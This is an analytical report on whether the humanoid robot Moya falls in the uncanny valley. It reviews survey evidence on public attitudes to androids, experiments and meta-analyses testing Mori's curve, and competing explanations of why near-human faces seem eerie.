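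The study also does not show that attitudes are changing, because the March and June releases give the same fieldwork dates and appear to describe a single survey. Hexagon called its March findings the first wave, and *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) presented the June results as a sign of growing support.

The company United Robotics surveyed nearly 8,000 people in the US, France, Canada, Italy and Germany about androids, which makes its results more relevant to Moya. OODA Loop reports that an average of 60% were uncomfortable with androids and didn't want robots to resemble people, or even to have human traits such as limbs or a face. This is far more than the 28% who preferred machine-like robots in Hexagon's study. Part of the difference probably comes from how the question was asked, since respondents could object to androids without picking an alternative, and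 part may come from the absence of Asian countries. The result is also poor evidence for an uncanny valley, because people who reject even limbs and faces dislike human likeness in general, not only when it is nearly complete.

People's comfort with robots also depends on where the robots work. Capelouto (2026), in *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*, reported a US survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov for the news site Semafor. Most people were comfortable with robots in a grocery shop's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% were comfortable with them at the self-checkout. The article gives no sample size, and the results it reports cover where robots work, not how they look. Moya would face this reluctance in a station or a bank even if it looked less human.

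In smaller studies, researchers can ask people why they object. For *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, presented in August 2025, Radka, Layne and Cakmak recruited 76 people in the US and the UK through an online research platform. The participants compared AI-generated pictures of two ways to help an older person at home, either with a humanoid robot or with a machine built for a single task, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum.

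In a first study of 40 people, 18 preferred the special-purpose machines overall, 15 preferred the humanoid and 7 would have accepted either. A difference of three people could easily be chance. In a second study of 36 people, 58% put the special-purpose machines first and about 36% the humanoid. About a fifth found the humanoid unacceptable overall, though the share ranged from 17% to 56% for individual tasks. The researchers told participants to assume that all the robots were extensively tested and approved by the US medical regulator, so real products might do worse.

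Preferences depended heavily on the task. In the first study, dressing was the only task for which more than half of participants chose the humanoid. This should interest DroidUp because dressing someone is closer to care work than vacuuming is. But the second group, who rated the same tasks, said they would rather have a human help with dressing than either machine.

The written answers suggest that a robot can disturb people even without a human face. The humanoid in the pictures had a blank black screen for a face, which one participant called "eerie" and another compared to a void and a security camera. Shown photographs of real humanoid robots, some participants liked the most human-looking ones best, while others preferred those that looked like machines. A plainer face on Moya could therefore still unsettle some people.

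### Whether meeting a robot changes minds

Meeting Moya in person might change how people feel about it. In *People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens*, the technology journalist John Koetsier (2026) reported in September on a survey that seems to support this. It found that 78% of people were fairly negative about humanoid robots, but 88% of the few who had interacted with one had a positive experience. Their interest in buying one was nearly three times that of people who knew such robots only from films and television. Koetsier doesn't identify the pollster, sample size or question wording, so these figures are much harder to assess than Hexagon's.

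The two figures don't establish Koetsier's conclusion that scepticism "flips completely" when people meet a robot, because the 78% measures opinions of humanoid robots in general and the 88% measures how one encounter went. A visitor can enjoy shaking a robot's hand at a trade fair and still not want one at home.

The figures on buying are a fairer comparison, but people who have met a humanoid robot are unlikely to be typical of the public. Suppose that 20% of the public are robot enthusiasts and that half of them would buy a humanoid robot, compared with 5% of everyone else. Suppose too that 20% of the enthusiasts have met one, because they go to demonstrations, but only 2% of the others have. Enthusiasts then make up about 71% of the people who have met a robot and 17% of those who haven't. As a result, 37% of the people who have met a robot would buy one, compared with 13% of the rest.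 The first figure is nearly three times the second, even though meeting a robot changed nobody's mind in this example.

Meeting a robot may still change how people feel about it. idw's *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?* ("The beginning of a wonderful friendship?", 2026), a University of Potsdam announcement from November, presents interaction as decisive for whether people accept robots. Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher quoted by Hexagon, said that fear often disappears when people meet a robot, "especially a small, friendly one". Moya is the height of an adult, so his remark may not apply to it.

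Some people with far more experience of robots than the average trade-fair visitor were also more negative. At a 2025 workshop, Radka and colleagues asked six people with disabilities, who already used assistive robots at home, whether they would like a humanoid to help with everyday tasks. All six said no, and one said "that would be creepy". The sample was tiny, and none of them had lived with a humanoid. But they knew what it is like to depend on a machine every day, which the online participants mostly had to imagine.

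A randomised experiment could separate the effect of meeting Moya from differences in who chooses to meet it. Researchers could show several hundred people Moya's video, ask how uneasy it made them, and then randomly assign them either to meet the robot for ten minutes or to watch more footage. Enthusiasts would be spread about evenly across the two groups, so any later difference in unease, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the meeting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% uneasy to 50%, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group. The meetings would take roughly 64 hours, which a company with its own showroom could easily accommodate.

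Another group could meet one of DroidUp's ordinary humanoid robots, which would show whether contact improves reactions to an android as much as to a plainer machine. Researchers would also have to count the people who refused to approach Moya or left early, because leaving them out would make the robot look more welcome than it was. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

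### Whether East Asians like humanlike robots more

According to Hexagon, 75% of adults in China have seen or used a robot in real life and 63% would be comfortable with one at home, compared with 30% and 32% in the UK. These figures seem at first to fit the common view that East Asians welcome humanlike robots that Westerners find creepy. Hexagon attributed the contrast to exposure, arguing that people worry most where robots are least visible.

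That explanation fits the UK but fits China much less well. Compare the Cloud puts exposure in South Korea at 73%, almost the same as in China, yet 44% of Chinese adults were worried, compared with 29% of South Korean adults. China's level of worry matches Germany's and is one percentage point below that of the US and Brazil. Chinese adults were also the most excited about robots' potential, at 81%, so many must have been both excited and worried. Even a perfect correlation between higher exposure and lower worry across the nine countries wouldn't show that contact with robots makes individuals less worried, because the countries also differ in income, industry and the kinds of robot people meet.

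Respondents also disagreed on what a robot is. Hexagon found that 76% of Chinese adults and 56% of British adults considered AI chatbots to be robots. Neither of its releases gives a Chinese figure for the choice between machine-like and human-like designs, which would be the figure most relevant to Moya. UBTECH took thousands of advance orders for its androids in China, which shows that there are willing buyers but not how the rest of the population feels.

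The evidence for Japan is better. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) ran three online experiments with American and Japanese participants. Participants saw a picture of a robot and rated from 0 to 10 how "creeped out", uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with it. The researchers reversed these scores to measure comfort. The android pictured was Nadine, which a roboticist designed to look like herself. In a database that rates robots' human likeness out of 100, Nadine scores about 97 and Kuri, a simple home robot, scores about 23.

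In the first experiment, Americans' comfort fell from 7.20 for Kuri to 4.87 for Nadine. Japanese participants' comfort fell from 6.22 to 5.47, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The Japanese participants were less comfortable than the Americans with Kuri and Jibo, both simple robots, so they had no general fondness for robots. The second experiment added a photograph of Nadine's designer, which the researchers labelled as a human for some participants and as a robot for others.

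| Picture | Comfort, US | Comfort, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The designer, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

The Japanese participants were clearly less comfortable with Nadine than with Kuri this time, although the drop was about half the size of the American one. The claim in the paper's abstract that human likeness lowered comfort among Americans but not among Japanese participants is therefore too strong. It would be more accurate to say that the Japanese participants were less averse to human likeness than the Americans were.

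Americans' comfort with the same photograph also fell by 3.74 points when the researchers called the woman a robot, and their comfort with Nadine was only 1.27 points lower still. Much of the discomfort seems to have come from what people believed they were looking at. The label may not explain the whole drop, though, because the researchers also described the robots as companions and assistants for the home.

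The way people use rating scales could explain part of the national difference. Researchers have often found that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of a scale, which would pull their averages towards the middle. In the table, Japanese participants scored the human lower and the android higher than Americans did, which fits this pattern.

But scale use can't easily explain the third experiment, in which American and Japanese comfort moved in opposite directions. Castelo and Sarvary showed participants Pepper, a moderately humanlike robot, and told some of them that it could understand and express emotions. This lowered American comfort from 6.78 to 5.86 and raised Japanese comfort from 5.02 to 5.64, though the rise was only just statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. DroidUp advertises Moya's emotional expression, and the result suggests that this could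 make people more comfortable in one country and less comfortable in another. Even so, the Japanese participants were no more comfortable with the emotional Pepper than the Americans were.

Other studies have found conflicting results. Kamide and Arai (2017), in *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan*, varied the human features of a robot in a story and found that Americans were more comfortable with it than Japanese respondents were. Among the earlier work that Castelo and Sarvary reviewed, British participants had more negative feelings about humanoid robots than Japanese participants did. But Australians who interacted with an android found it more likeable than Japanese participants did. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, wrote that the literature on such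 differences had long been very confused and that nearly all of it relied on questionnaires.

At most, the evidence suggests that Japanese people mind androids less than Americans do when judging them from pictures. It doesn't support a general East Asian liking for humanlike robots, and the finding shouldn't be extended to China or South Korea without asking people there. Nationality is also a poor guide to any one person's reaction. Castelo and Sarvary found many exceptions to the averages in every condition they tested, including Americans who were more comfortable with a highly humanlike robot than many of the Japanese participants were.

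## The uncanny valley curve and whether it exists

The writers who placed Moya in the uncanny valley relied on a graph that a Japanese engineer drew from intuition in 1970. Researchers have since tested it on thousands of people and found good evidence that some humanlike figures put people off, but their results conflict on the shape of the curve, and some show no dip.

### Mori's essay

Masahiro Mori was a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology when he published the idea of the uncanny valley in *Energy*, a magazine of the oil company Esso's Japanese subsidiary. Karl MacDorman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and the journalist Norri Kageki produced the first English translation Mori authorised, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012). Mori's graph plots affinity against human likeness. He compared the relation between them to a hike towards a summit, which sometimes goes downhill.

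An industrial robot, with no face or legs, sits near the bottom left because people feel hardly any affinity for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs is halfway up the first hill. Mori placed a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of the valley. Someone might take it for a real hand until a handshake reveals its limp grip and coldness, and then affinity turns negative. A puppet from bunraku, a traditional Japanese puppet theatre, is further right and higher up, and a healthy person is at the top of the second hill.

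Mori granted that the puppet is less realistic than the prosthetic hand up close, but he placed it nearer the human end of the graph because a theatre audience sits at a distance and takes in its movements as a whole. Human likeness therefore depends partly on how people see a thing, which makes the horizontal axis harder to measure than it looks on the graph.

Mori thought movement makes the curve's peaks higher and its valley deeper. A switched-off industrial robot is only a greasy machine, but people start to warm to it once its gripper moves like a human hand. A prosthetic hand becomes eerier when its fingers move, and as another example Mori imagined mannequins starting to move while a craftsman searches a workshop at night. He also described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face and a smile that turned creepy at half speed.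 Moya's small facial movements carry the same risk, since a face that looks fine in a photograph can seem creepy in motion just because the timing is off.

Mori advised designers to aim for the curve's first peak rather than its second, which would rule out robots as humanlike as Moya. He predicted that deliberately nonhuman designs could create affinity without risking the uncanny valley. His examples were glasses, which look nothing like eyeballs but can suit a face, and a hand made by a carver of Buddha statues, which can be beautiful without fingerprints or skin colour.

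Mori's essay contains no data. He ran no experiment and gave neither axis of the curve a unit. In *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), he said the valley was his intuition. He had disliked wax figures since childhood, and the electronic prosthetic hands being developed when he wrote the essay gave him the same sensation. No robot of the time looked human. He considered the essay more advice to robot designers than a scientific statement, but it is specific enough for others to test.

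### How a study can find a valley

Researchers usually show people a range of figures, ask how human each one looks and how they feel about it, and average the answers for each figure. They then fit a curve. A straight line cannot bend and a quadratic curve turns only once, so the simplest polynomial that can rise, fall and rise again is a cubic. Let h be human likeness, from 0 for a plain machine to 1 for a human, and let A be affinity. An invented example is:

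A(h) = 100(h³/3 − 0.6h² + 0.32h)

Its slope shows where affinity rises and falls:

A′(h) = 100(h² − 1.2h + 0.32) = 100(h − 0.4)(h − 0.8)

Affinity rises to 5.33 at h = 0.4, falls to 4.27 at h = 0.8, and rises back to 5.33 at h = 1. This valley is much shallower than Mori's, which drops below zero and is followed by a second peak higher than the first.

A cubic that fits the data well does not prove that there is a dip. If the last coefficient in the example changes from 0.32 to 0.36, the slope becomes 100(h − 0.6)², which is never negative, so affinity levels off at h = 0.6 and then rises again. A fitted curve ah³ + bh² + ch + d with positive a has a dip only if b² > 3ac, and researchers can observe the whole dip only if both turning points lie within the range of figures they tested.

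Researchers can miss a real valley if they test too narrow a range of human likeness. Suppose the first curve is true but their most humanlike robot has h = 0.5. They would see affinity climb to 5.33 and then slip to 5.17, which most of them would call a plateau. If they tested only figures above 0.8, they would see affinity rise throughout.

### Tests with real robot faces

Mathur and Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a social world with robot partners*, used photographs of 80 real robots. They asked people how friendly and enjoyable, or how creepy, it would be to deal with each robot in an everyday situation, such as asking a question at a museum's information booth. Likability dipped as the faces became more human and then recovered. A valley also appeared with a second set of faces, which the researchers edited to have more control over the images.

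Mathur and Reichling also measured trust indirectly, by having people decide how much money to entrust to each robot in an investment game. The valley appeared here too, though Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* describes the effect on trust as weaker and more nuanced than the effect on liking. This is some evidence that the valley affects how people act as well as what they report feeling.

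Few of the 80 faces looked almost fully human, the region Mori cared about most. *Uncanny but not confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020) used a larger set of 182 faces, 122 robot and 60 human. All faced the camera with a neutral expression, and the researchers made sure that every part of the human-likeness scale was well covered. At six universities and colleges in the US, Hungary, the Netherlands and Italy, 358 people rated how human and how likable the faces looked, each on a scale from −100 to 100, in separate sessions about a week apart.

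| Point on the fitted curve | Human likeness | The same on a scale from 0 to 1 | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | 0.10 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | 0.38 | −67.4 |
| Final peak | 93.2 | 0.97 | 59.6 |

The curve rises, falls and rises again as Mori predicted, with a drop of 49 points from the first peak. But the most disliked faces were more mechanical than human, whereas Mori placed the valley among almost human faces. Participants almost always recognised these disliked faces as robots. Faces that about half of the participants took for human, at 0.71 on the rescaled axis, were not disliked on average.

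Even at the first peak, people mildly disliked the average face, which is also a problem for Mori's advice. A designer who chooses a plainly mechanical face may avoid the worst reactions without making people like the robot much.

Kim, de Visser and Phillips (2022) used the full spectrum of real humanlike robots to argue in *Two uncanny valleys* that the curve has two dips. A cubic cannot show both, because a curve that rises, falls, rises, falls and rises again has four turning points and needs a polynomial of at least the fifth degree. Mathur and colleagues fitted a sixth-degree polynomial, which could have shown a second valley, but found only one valley. The disagreement could come from the choice of robots or from the ratings, and it is a reason not to treat any version of the curve as settled.

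### What the meta-analyses add

The meta-analysis *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots. It included only studies of real robots, shown live or in photographs and videos, that used the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of five-point scales for rating robots. In the best-fitting curve, a cubic, liking rose with human likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the scale, but did not fall.

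This looks like the plateau in the second invented curve, but it could equally be the first curve cut short, because hardly any robot in the pooled studies scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness. A third of the evaluations were of NAO, a small plastic humanoid robot that few people would mistake for a person. Mara and colleagues rightly concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the valley. Human likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in liking between samples, so other things about the robots and the studies mattered far more.

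*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) found that the effect was statistically significant. *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) reports that the meta-analysis pooled 72 experiments and found a large effect.

The two meta-analyses are less contradictory than they seem. Mara and colleagues excluded virtual characters and morphs (computer blends of two images), which removed most of the highly humanlike figures. Diel and colleagues compared several ways of making the figures and several measures of the reaction. An effect size also summarises how much worse people react to some figures than to others, so it can be large without establishing where the valley lies or whether liking recovers smoothly beyond it.

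Counting studies gives no clearer answer. Diel and MacDorman (2021) state in *Creepy cats and strange high houses* that more than two-thirds of studies report the effect. An earlier review by Kätsyri and colleagues, as summarised by Mara and colleagues, found that most studies supported a steady rise in affinity and that evidence for a dip was scarce. Reviewers can reach such different totals if one counts any aversion to a humanlike figure as support and another requires the full curve. A count also gives a study of 20 people the same weight as one of 358 and leaves out unpublished failed studies.

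### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The newest experiments mostly find a dip, but none covers the whole range of real robots as densely as the 182 faces did. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), participants rated eight images each of mechanical robots, androids and people. The androids scored lowest on liking, friendliness and how relaxed they made participants feel. But with only three categories, a U-shape means only that the middle one scored below the other two. On most questions, the androids and robots also scored closer to each other than to the humans, so the gap between people and machines was larger than the dip.

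Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, morphed pictures of four robots into four computer-generated human faces. Thirty-three adults rated the familiarity of eight intermediate steps, and the ratings fell in the middle of the range. Blurring the faces made the fall smaller and significantly raised ratings from the second step to the sixth. The depth of the valley therefore depends on how clearly people can see the face, so viewers who watched a compressed clip of Moya on a phone may have reacted more mildly than they would to the same face a metre away.

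Honda and colleagues recruited only people without strong psychological resistance to humanoid robots, which excluded some of the people most likely to find the faces creepy. The dip might have been deeper in a random sample.

Even producing a scale of human likeness is difficult. For *When a feature becomes a bug* (2026), researchers made five versions of eight faces, from clearly robotic to fully human, and 100 people rated how eerie each one was and whether it showed a human or a robot. The level of human likeness generally affected both ratings, but participants did not reliably tell all five levels apart. The researchers kept three levels for their main experiment, which is enough to compare an ambiguous face with a clear one but too few to trace the curve.

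### Objections to the evidence

Critics often point out that the choice of figures shown to people can create or hide a valley. Some earlier studies used as few as three, all near the human end, where Mathur and colleagues found that liking only rises. Their evenly spread set of faces is the best answer to this criticism so far, but they filled the human end with photographs of real people. The robots averaged −53.5 for human likeness and the humans 71.5. Much of the final rise in liking therefore shows that people like human faces, and there is less evidence that they would like an android that looked equally human.

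Morphs avoid gaps in human likeness, since a computer can produce a face at any step between robot and human. But a morph halfway between a metal head and a person may have see-through features or a combination of parts that no engineer would build, and viewers may dislike those flaws rather than the degree of human likeness. Photographs of real robots contain no blending errors, but the robots differ in age, sex, hair and style as well as in likeness. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* (2017) confirmed a valley with morphs in samples of 226 and 336 people, and Mathur and colleagues found one with real robot faces. The flaws of one method are unlikely to explain both results.

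However, carefully matched images do not always produce a dip. Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix (2013), in *Does the Uncanny Valley Exist?*, altered the proportions and level of detail of digital human faces and found a mostly straight-line relation between human likeness and emotional response. *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* describes a later experiment by Kätsyri and colleagues, which found a straight line with painted faces and a flattening with computer-generated ones. These results suggest that a near-human face seems eerie only when something else about it is wrong.

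Most of these studies used still pictures, although Mori expected movement to deepen the valley. Mara and colleagues found that moving robots seemed more human than static ones, by 0.35 points out of a possible four, but no more or less likable. Movement also did not change the shape of the curve. Their conclusion that this part of the hypothesis must be rejected is too strong, because only 19 of the 131 evaluations were of static robots, and the people who coded the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved at all (their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

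*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley and trust, describes a 2015 experiment in which Destephe and colleagues tested reactions to movement directly, using videos of the humanoid robot WABIAN-2R. Viewers rated moderately humanlike movements as the eeriest. But the robot's attractiveness was a better predictor than its eeriness of whether they would accept it at work. The experiment used only one robot, and participants did not see it in person.

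Researchers also disagree about what affinity means. The Japanese word is *shinwakan*, roughly a familiar feeling, and different studies have measured it as familiarity, liking, comfort or the absence of eeriness. These measures can give different results, because a robot may be attractive and eerie at once. Discover quoted Mathur calling the reaction to the least likable robots "a complex feeling of revulsion and creepiness", which is more than a lack of warmth.

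Whether people appear to like or dislike mechanical robots depends heavily on the question researchers ask, and neither answer is wrong. Most of the robots in both Mara and colleagues' studies and Mathur and colleagues' study were mechanical, but their median likability in the former was 3.92 out of 5, well above the midpoint, while they averaged −32.9 in the latter. Mara and colleagues' participants often met a whole robot or saw it move, and rated it from dislike to like. Mathur and colleagues' participants saw a photograph of an unsmiling face and rated it on a scale with "creepy" at the lower end.

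Scores for human likeness are also hard to compare. In one database, the android Nadine scores close to the maximum, which is about where likability peaks on Mathur and colleagues' curve. Yet Nadine was the android that made Castelo and Sarvary's American participants least comfortable. The database's scale and Mathur and colleagues' scale may measure different things, or people may react worse to a face once they know it belongs to a robot.

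### Robertson's criticism

In *No Place for Robots* (2020), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that English-speaking researchers have misread Mori and turned his speculation into something like a law of nature. The Japanese word *bukimi* means eerie or disconcerting. Writers who translated it as "uncanny" tied the idea to essays by Sigmund Freud and the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch, neither of whom Mori mentions. Robertson also points out that the translators redrew the graphs. Mori's simpler graph plotted only a toy robot and a puppet. His fuller one had a "physically disabled person" on the part of the curve that rises out of the valley, which the translators left out.

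These points matter for judging what Mori thought, including his insensitivity towards disabled people. They have little bearing on the experiments, because whether the results show a dip doesn't depend on what Mori called it. Not all of the translators' changes are distortions. For example, they added the prosthetic hand to the simple graph, but the essay's text puts the hand near the bottom of the valley, and Mori reviewed the translation.

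Robertson also doubts that everyone reacts in the same way, and expects age, culture, religion and many other factors to make a difference. Americans and Japanese people differed in how comfortable they were with Nadine, which supports her view. An average curve can show a valley even if many people's individual curves do not.

Robertson also argues that Mori ignored time. In an experiment by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and colleagues, people needed about two seconds to notice that a slightly moving android was not human. She infers that the eerie feeling lasts only a moment, but the experiment does not show how long any unease lasted after that. Her argument also assumes that the feeling comes from discovering a mistake. In Mathur and colleagues' study, participants almost never mistook the most disliked faces for human, so there was rarely a mistake to discover. Robertson is probably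 right that familiarity weakens the feeling, but testing that takes repeated meetings.

### Whether the effect is "well-documented"

Some researchers share SlashGear's view that the uncanny valley is "well-documented". *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* (2025) uses the same phrase, and *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* (2026) treats the valley as confirmed but describes its border as unclear.

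Many experiments have found that people react worse to some humanlike figures than to figures that look either less or more human, and the largest test with real faces found a deep valley. These findings support the phrase "uncanny valley" as a modest claim, but they don't establish Mori's whole graph. Researchers have not agreed on where the valley lies, how many valleys there are or whether movement deepens them, and the evidence for the far side comes largely from photographs of people.

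SlashGear says machines only get weirder as they become more lifelike, but in both Mori's hypothesis and Mathur and colleagues' data, liking recovers before they become fully humanlike.

### What it would take to place Moya on the curve

None of the experiments described here included Moya. Most predate it, and Honda and colleagues collected ratings of other robots in late 2024. The articles that put Moya in the valley cited no ratings, and their placement of it is a guess based on the writers' own unease.

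Knowing how uneasy people feel about a robot isn't enough to place it on the curve. On the invented curve, affinity is 4.8 at three different points, h = 0.25, h = 0.6 and h = 0.95. The first robot is plainly mechanical and the third is almost human, but affinity would rise for both if they looked more human. Only the second is on the slope down into the valley, where looking more human lowers affinity. Researchers therefore have to measure a robot's human likeness separately, on the same scale as other robots.

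Mathur and colleagues have made it fairly easy to compare Moya with other faces, because their 182 faces and average ratings are free for others to use. A researcher could add a frontal photograph of Moya with a neutral expression and ask new participants the same questions about the whole set. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 40 points, 40 raters would be enough to estimate Moya's average likability to within about 12 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a valley 49 points deep. The raters should include older people, because DroidUp hopes to serve them and the existing studies relied mostly on students.

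A single likability rating would hide mixed reactions to Moya, since some people may find its styling attractive and its face eerie. Ho and MacDorman (2018), in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, developed separate scales for humanness, eeriness, attractiveness and interpersonal warmth. Comments could provide a rougher measure. Ratajczyk's doctoral thesis used YouTube comments about robots to study the shape of the valley.

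Even a low score in the right region would not prove that Moya is in an uncanny valley, because people might just dislike its squint. The researcher would need to compare Moya with slightly different versions of itself. DroidUp could show people a version with a plainer face, the present one, and one with better-aligned eyes and a smoother gaze, first in photographs, then in videos and finally in the showroom. If people preferred both the plainer and the more human version to the present Moya, that would support the newspapers' claim that it is in the valley.

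## Why the face, walk and warm skin might disturb people

How DroidUp should change Moya depends on why people find it eerie. If the cause is that its eyes look more artificial than its skin, DroidUp should improve the eyes, but if people are disturbed because they struggle to tell whether Moya is human, better eyes could make it worse. Psychologists have tested these and other explanations with computer-generated faces, other androids and heated robot parts, so their results show only which explanations are plausible for Moya.

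### Four explanations of eeriness

A perceptual mismatch is a conflict between the features of a single figure, such as realistic skin around glassy eyes. If this kind of mismatch causes eeriness, someone can be certain that a figure is a robot and still find it eerie, because some parts look human and others do not. A robot with no realistic parts should be less disturbing.

The psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch argued in 1906 that people feel uneasy when they can't tell whether something is alive or human. If he was right, the figures that are hardest to classify should be the eeriest, and the unease should fade once people know what they are looking at.

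Another explanation is that people expect a robot that looks human to act human, as *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes, and mechanical movement violates that expectation. The same movement should not bother anyone on a metal robot. A mismatch can be visible in a photograph, but the robot usually has to do something to violate an expectation about its behaviour. Some researchers still treat both as prediction errors, which are differences between what the brain expects and what the senses detect.

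Mori suspected that the uncanny valley comes from a survival instinct that keeps people away from corpses and other dangers. In later versions of this idea, dull eyes or pale skin remind people of death or infectious disease. If this is right, pale skin should disturb people more than an equally unrealistic feature unrelated to illness, such as a visible seam. People who are more troubled by death should also react more strongly.

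Several of these causes could apply to the same feature. For example, Moya's pasty skin may have bothered the reader who complained about it because it didn't match the rest of the robot, or because it reminded them of illness.

### Testing mismatch against doubt

In *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016) designed an experiment for which the mismatch and doubt explanations predict different results. They laid photographs of six people, two animals and four objects over closely aligned computer models of the same subjects. They then varied the transparency of parts of each photograph to produce pictures that ranged from fully artificial to fully real.

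In one series of faces, every feature became real at the same rate. In the others, the skin, nose and eyebrows became real either before or after the eyes, eyelashes and mouth. A face could therefore be half real overall because every feature was half real, or because real skin surrounded artificial eyes. Comparing two such faces shows the effect of mismatched features at the same overall level of realism.

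The 548 participants, all undergraduates in a US university system, sorted the pictures as quickly as they could into real and computer-animated, then rated how eerie each one was. The results were evidence against the doubt explanation, because participants rated the plain computer models eeriest even though they recognised them fastest and most consistently. For human faces, the eeriest picture scored between 0.57 and 0.72 standard deviations higher, depending on the series, than the picture that divided participants most evenly.

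Mismatch explained eeriness better, though its effects were small. Human faces with mismatched features were eerier than evenly blended ones by 0.26 standard deviations when the skin became real first, and by 0.13 when the eyes and mouth did. For animals, the differences were 0.14 and 0.24, and for objects they were close to zero. A camera with a real lens and an artificial body evidently disturbs people less than a face with the same kind of mismatch.

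One result also fits poorly with the mismatch explanation. A plain computer model should be consistent because it contains no photographic parts, yet it was the eeriest picture. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay assume that modelling introduces other mismatches, because eyes are harder to model than skin. This assumption is plausible, but they could not remove the problem even with professionally made models. The assumption also makes the explanation hard to refute, since a researcher can probably find a hidden mismatch in any eerie face. MacDorman helped develop the theory, which is another reason to want independent tests.

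Other studies also count against the idea that faces are eerie because people doubt whether they are human. Mathur and colleagues' participants most disliked faces that were obviously robotic, and did not dislike the ambiguous ones. Honda and colleagues found that blurring faces made the valley shallower. If doubt caused the eeriness, blurring should have made the faces eerier, because it removes information. Blurring also hides conflicts between fine details, which may explain the result. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* found support for certain kinds of mismatch as a cause, but none for a link between ambiguity and dislike.

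The evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Uncanny* compared reactions to typical, atypical and ambiguous-looking robots and people, and found that both atypical features and ambiguity put people off. But an ambiguous figure may also have mismatched parts, so MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's blended pictures better isolate the effect of doubt about what a figure is. Critics of their experiment have argued that people avoid a figure they can't classify much as they avoid strangers. The pair rejected this in a 2017 reply, *Categorization-based stranger avoidance does not explain the uncanny valley effect*.

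Doubt about whether Moya is a human or a robot is a poor explanation for the reaction in February, because nearly everyone who called Moya creepy had read a headline or caption that identified it as a robot. Such doubt might matter more to someone who met Moya unexpectedly in a station.

The evidence that androids disturb people by reminding them of death is weaker because it is only a correlation. MacDorman and a colleague found that people who were more disturbed by graveyards, dead bodies or sleeping in a dead man's room also rated androids as eerier and colder. This fits the explanation, but people who are easily disturbed might react more strongly to both androids and reminders of death. The viewers' comparisons of Moya to a ghost add little evidence, since "ghost" is a common word for anything pale that moves oddly.

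### The face and eyes

Complaints about Moya's face focused on the eyes. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay found that artificial eyes, eyelashes and mouths made a human face eerier than artificial skin, noses and eyebrows did, although the first group covers a much smaller area. They suggested that realistic skin may lead people to expect realistic eyes, while realistic eyes raise expectations of the skin less.

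If that is right, DroidUp's work on the skin could have made Moya's gaze look worse. TechRadar's writer thought both the skin and the gaze fell short. Better eyes would probably help even with the same skin, but improving the skin further without improving the eyes would be risky.

The squint that readers noticed is a different kind of fault, unusual but not artificial, since many people have one. The review of uncanny valley hypotheses lists unusual features, such as oversized eyes on an otherwise humanlike character, as a possible cause of eeriness alongside differences in realism. *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* found that a distortion increases uncanniness more when the face is more realistic. People accept a cartoon whose eyes are too far apart, but would notice a much smaller error in a photograph.

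This could produce an uncanny valley without any special dislike of near-human things. Suppose that eeriness is the size of a face's flaws multiplied by people's sensitivity to them. As human likeness h rises from 0 to 1, let the flaws shrink as 1 − h and sensitivity grow as hⁿ:

eeriness = hⁿ(1 − h)

A crude face has large flaws that hardly matter, and a perfect face has none, so eeriness peaks in between. In an invented equation, the peak is at h = n/(n + 1), where h is how human the face looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and n reflects how closely people inspect it. If n = 1, the peak is halfway along the scale, and if n = 3, it is three-quarters of the way. The eeriest faces could therefore be at different points on the scale in different studies.

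DroidUp could straighten Moya's eyes or give the robot a more stylised face, which would make viewers less sensitive to any misalignment. The stylised face would probably be cheaper, but Moya would lose much of what distinguishes it from other robots.

Researchers know less about badly timed expressions. Mori's example of a smile that turns creepy at half speed was an anecdote, and MacDorman and Chattopadhyay used only still pictures. They thought that with moving faces the eeriest point might shift towards figures that look more human, which would make a robot as lifelike as Moya more likely to disturb people. Moya can return a smile only after its camera captures the visitor's face, its software chooses a response and its motors pull the silicone into shape, and each step takes time. A smile that arrives late, or reaches the mouth before the eyes, would be a mismatch that still pictures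 can't show.

The launch clips can't show whether the timing of Moya's smile disturbs people, but DroidUp could find out by playing the same smile at several speeds and delays and asking visitors to rate each version. If ratings fell sharply with a delay of a few tenths of a second, faster software would reduce people's discomfort more than better silicone would.

### The walk

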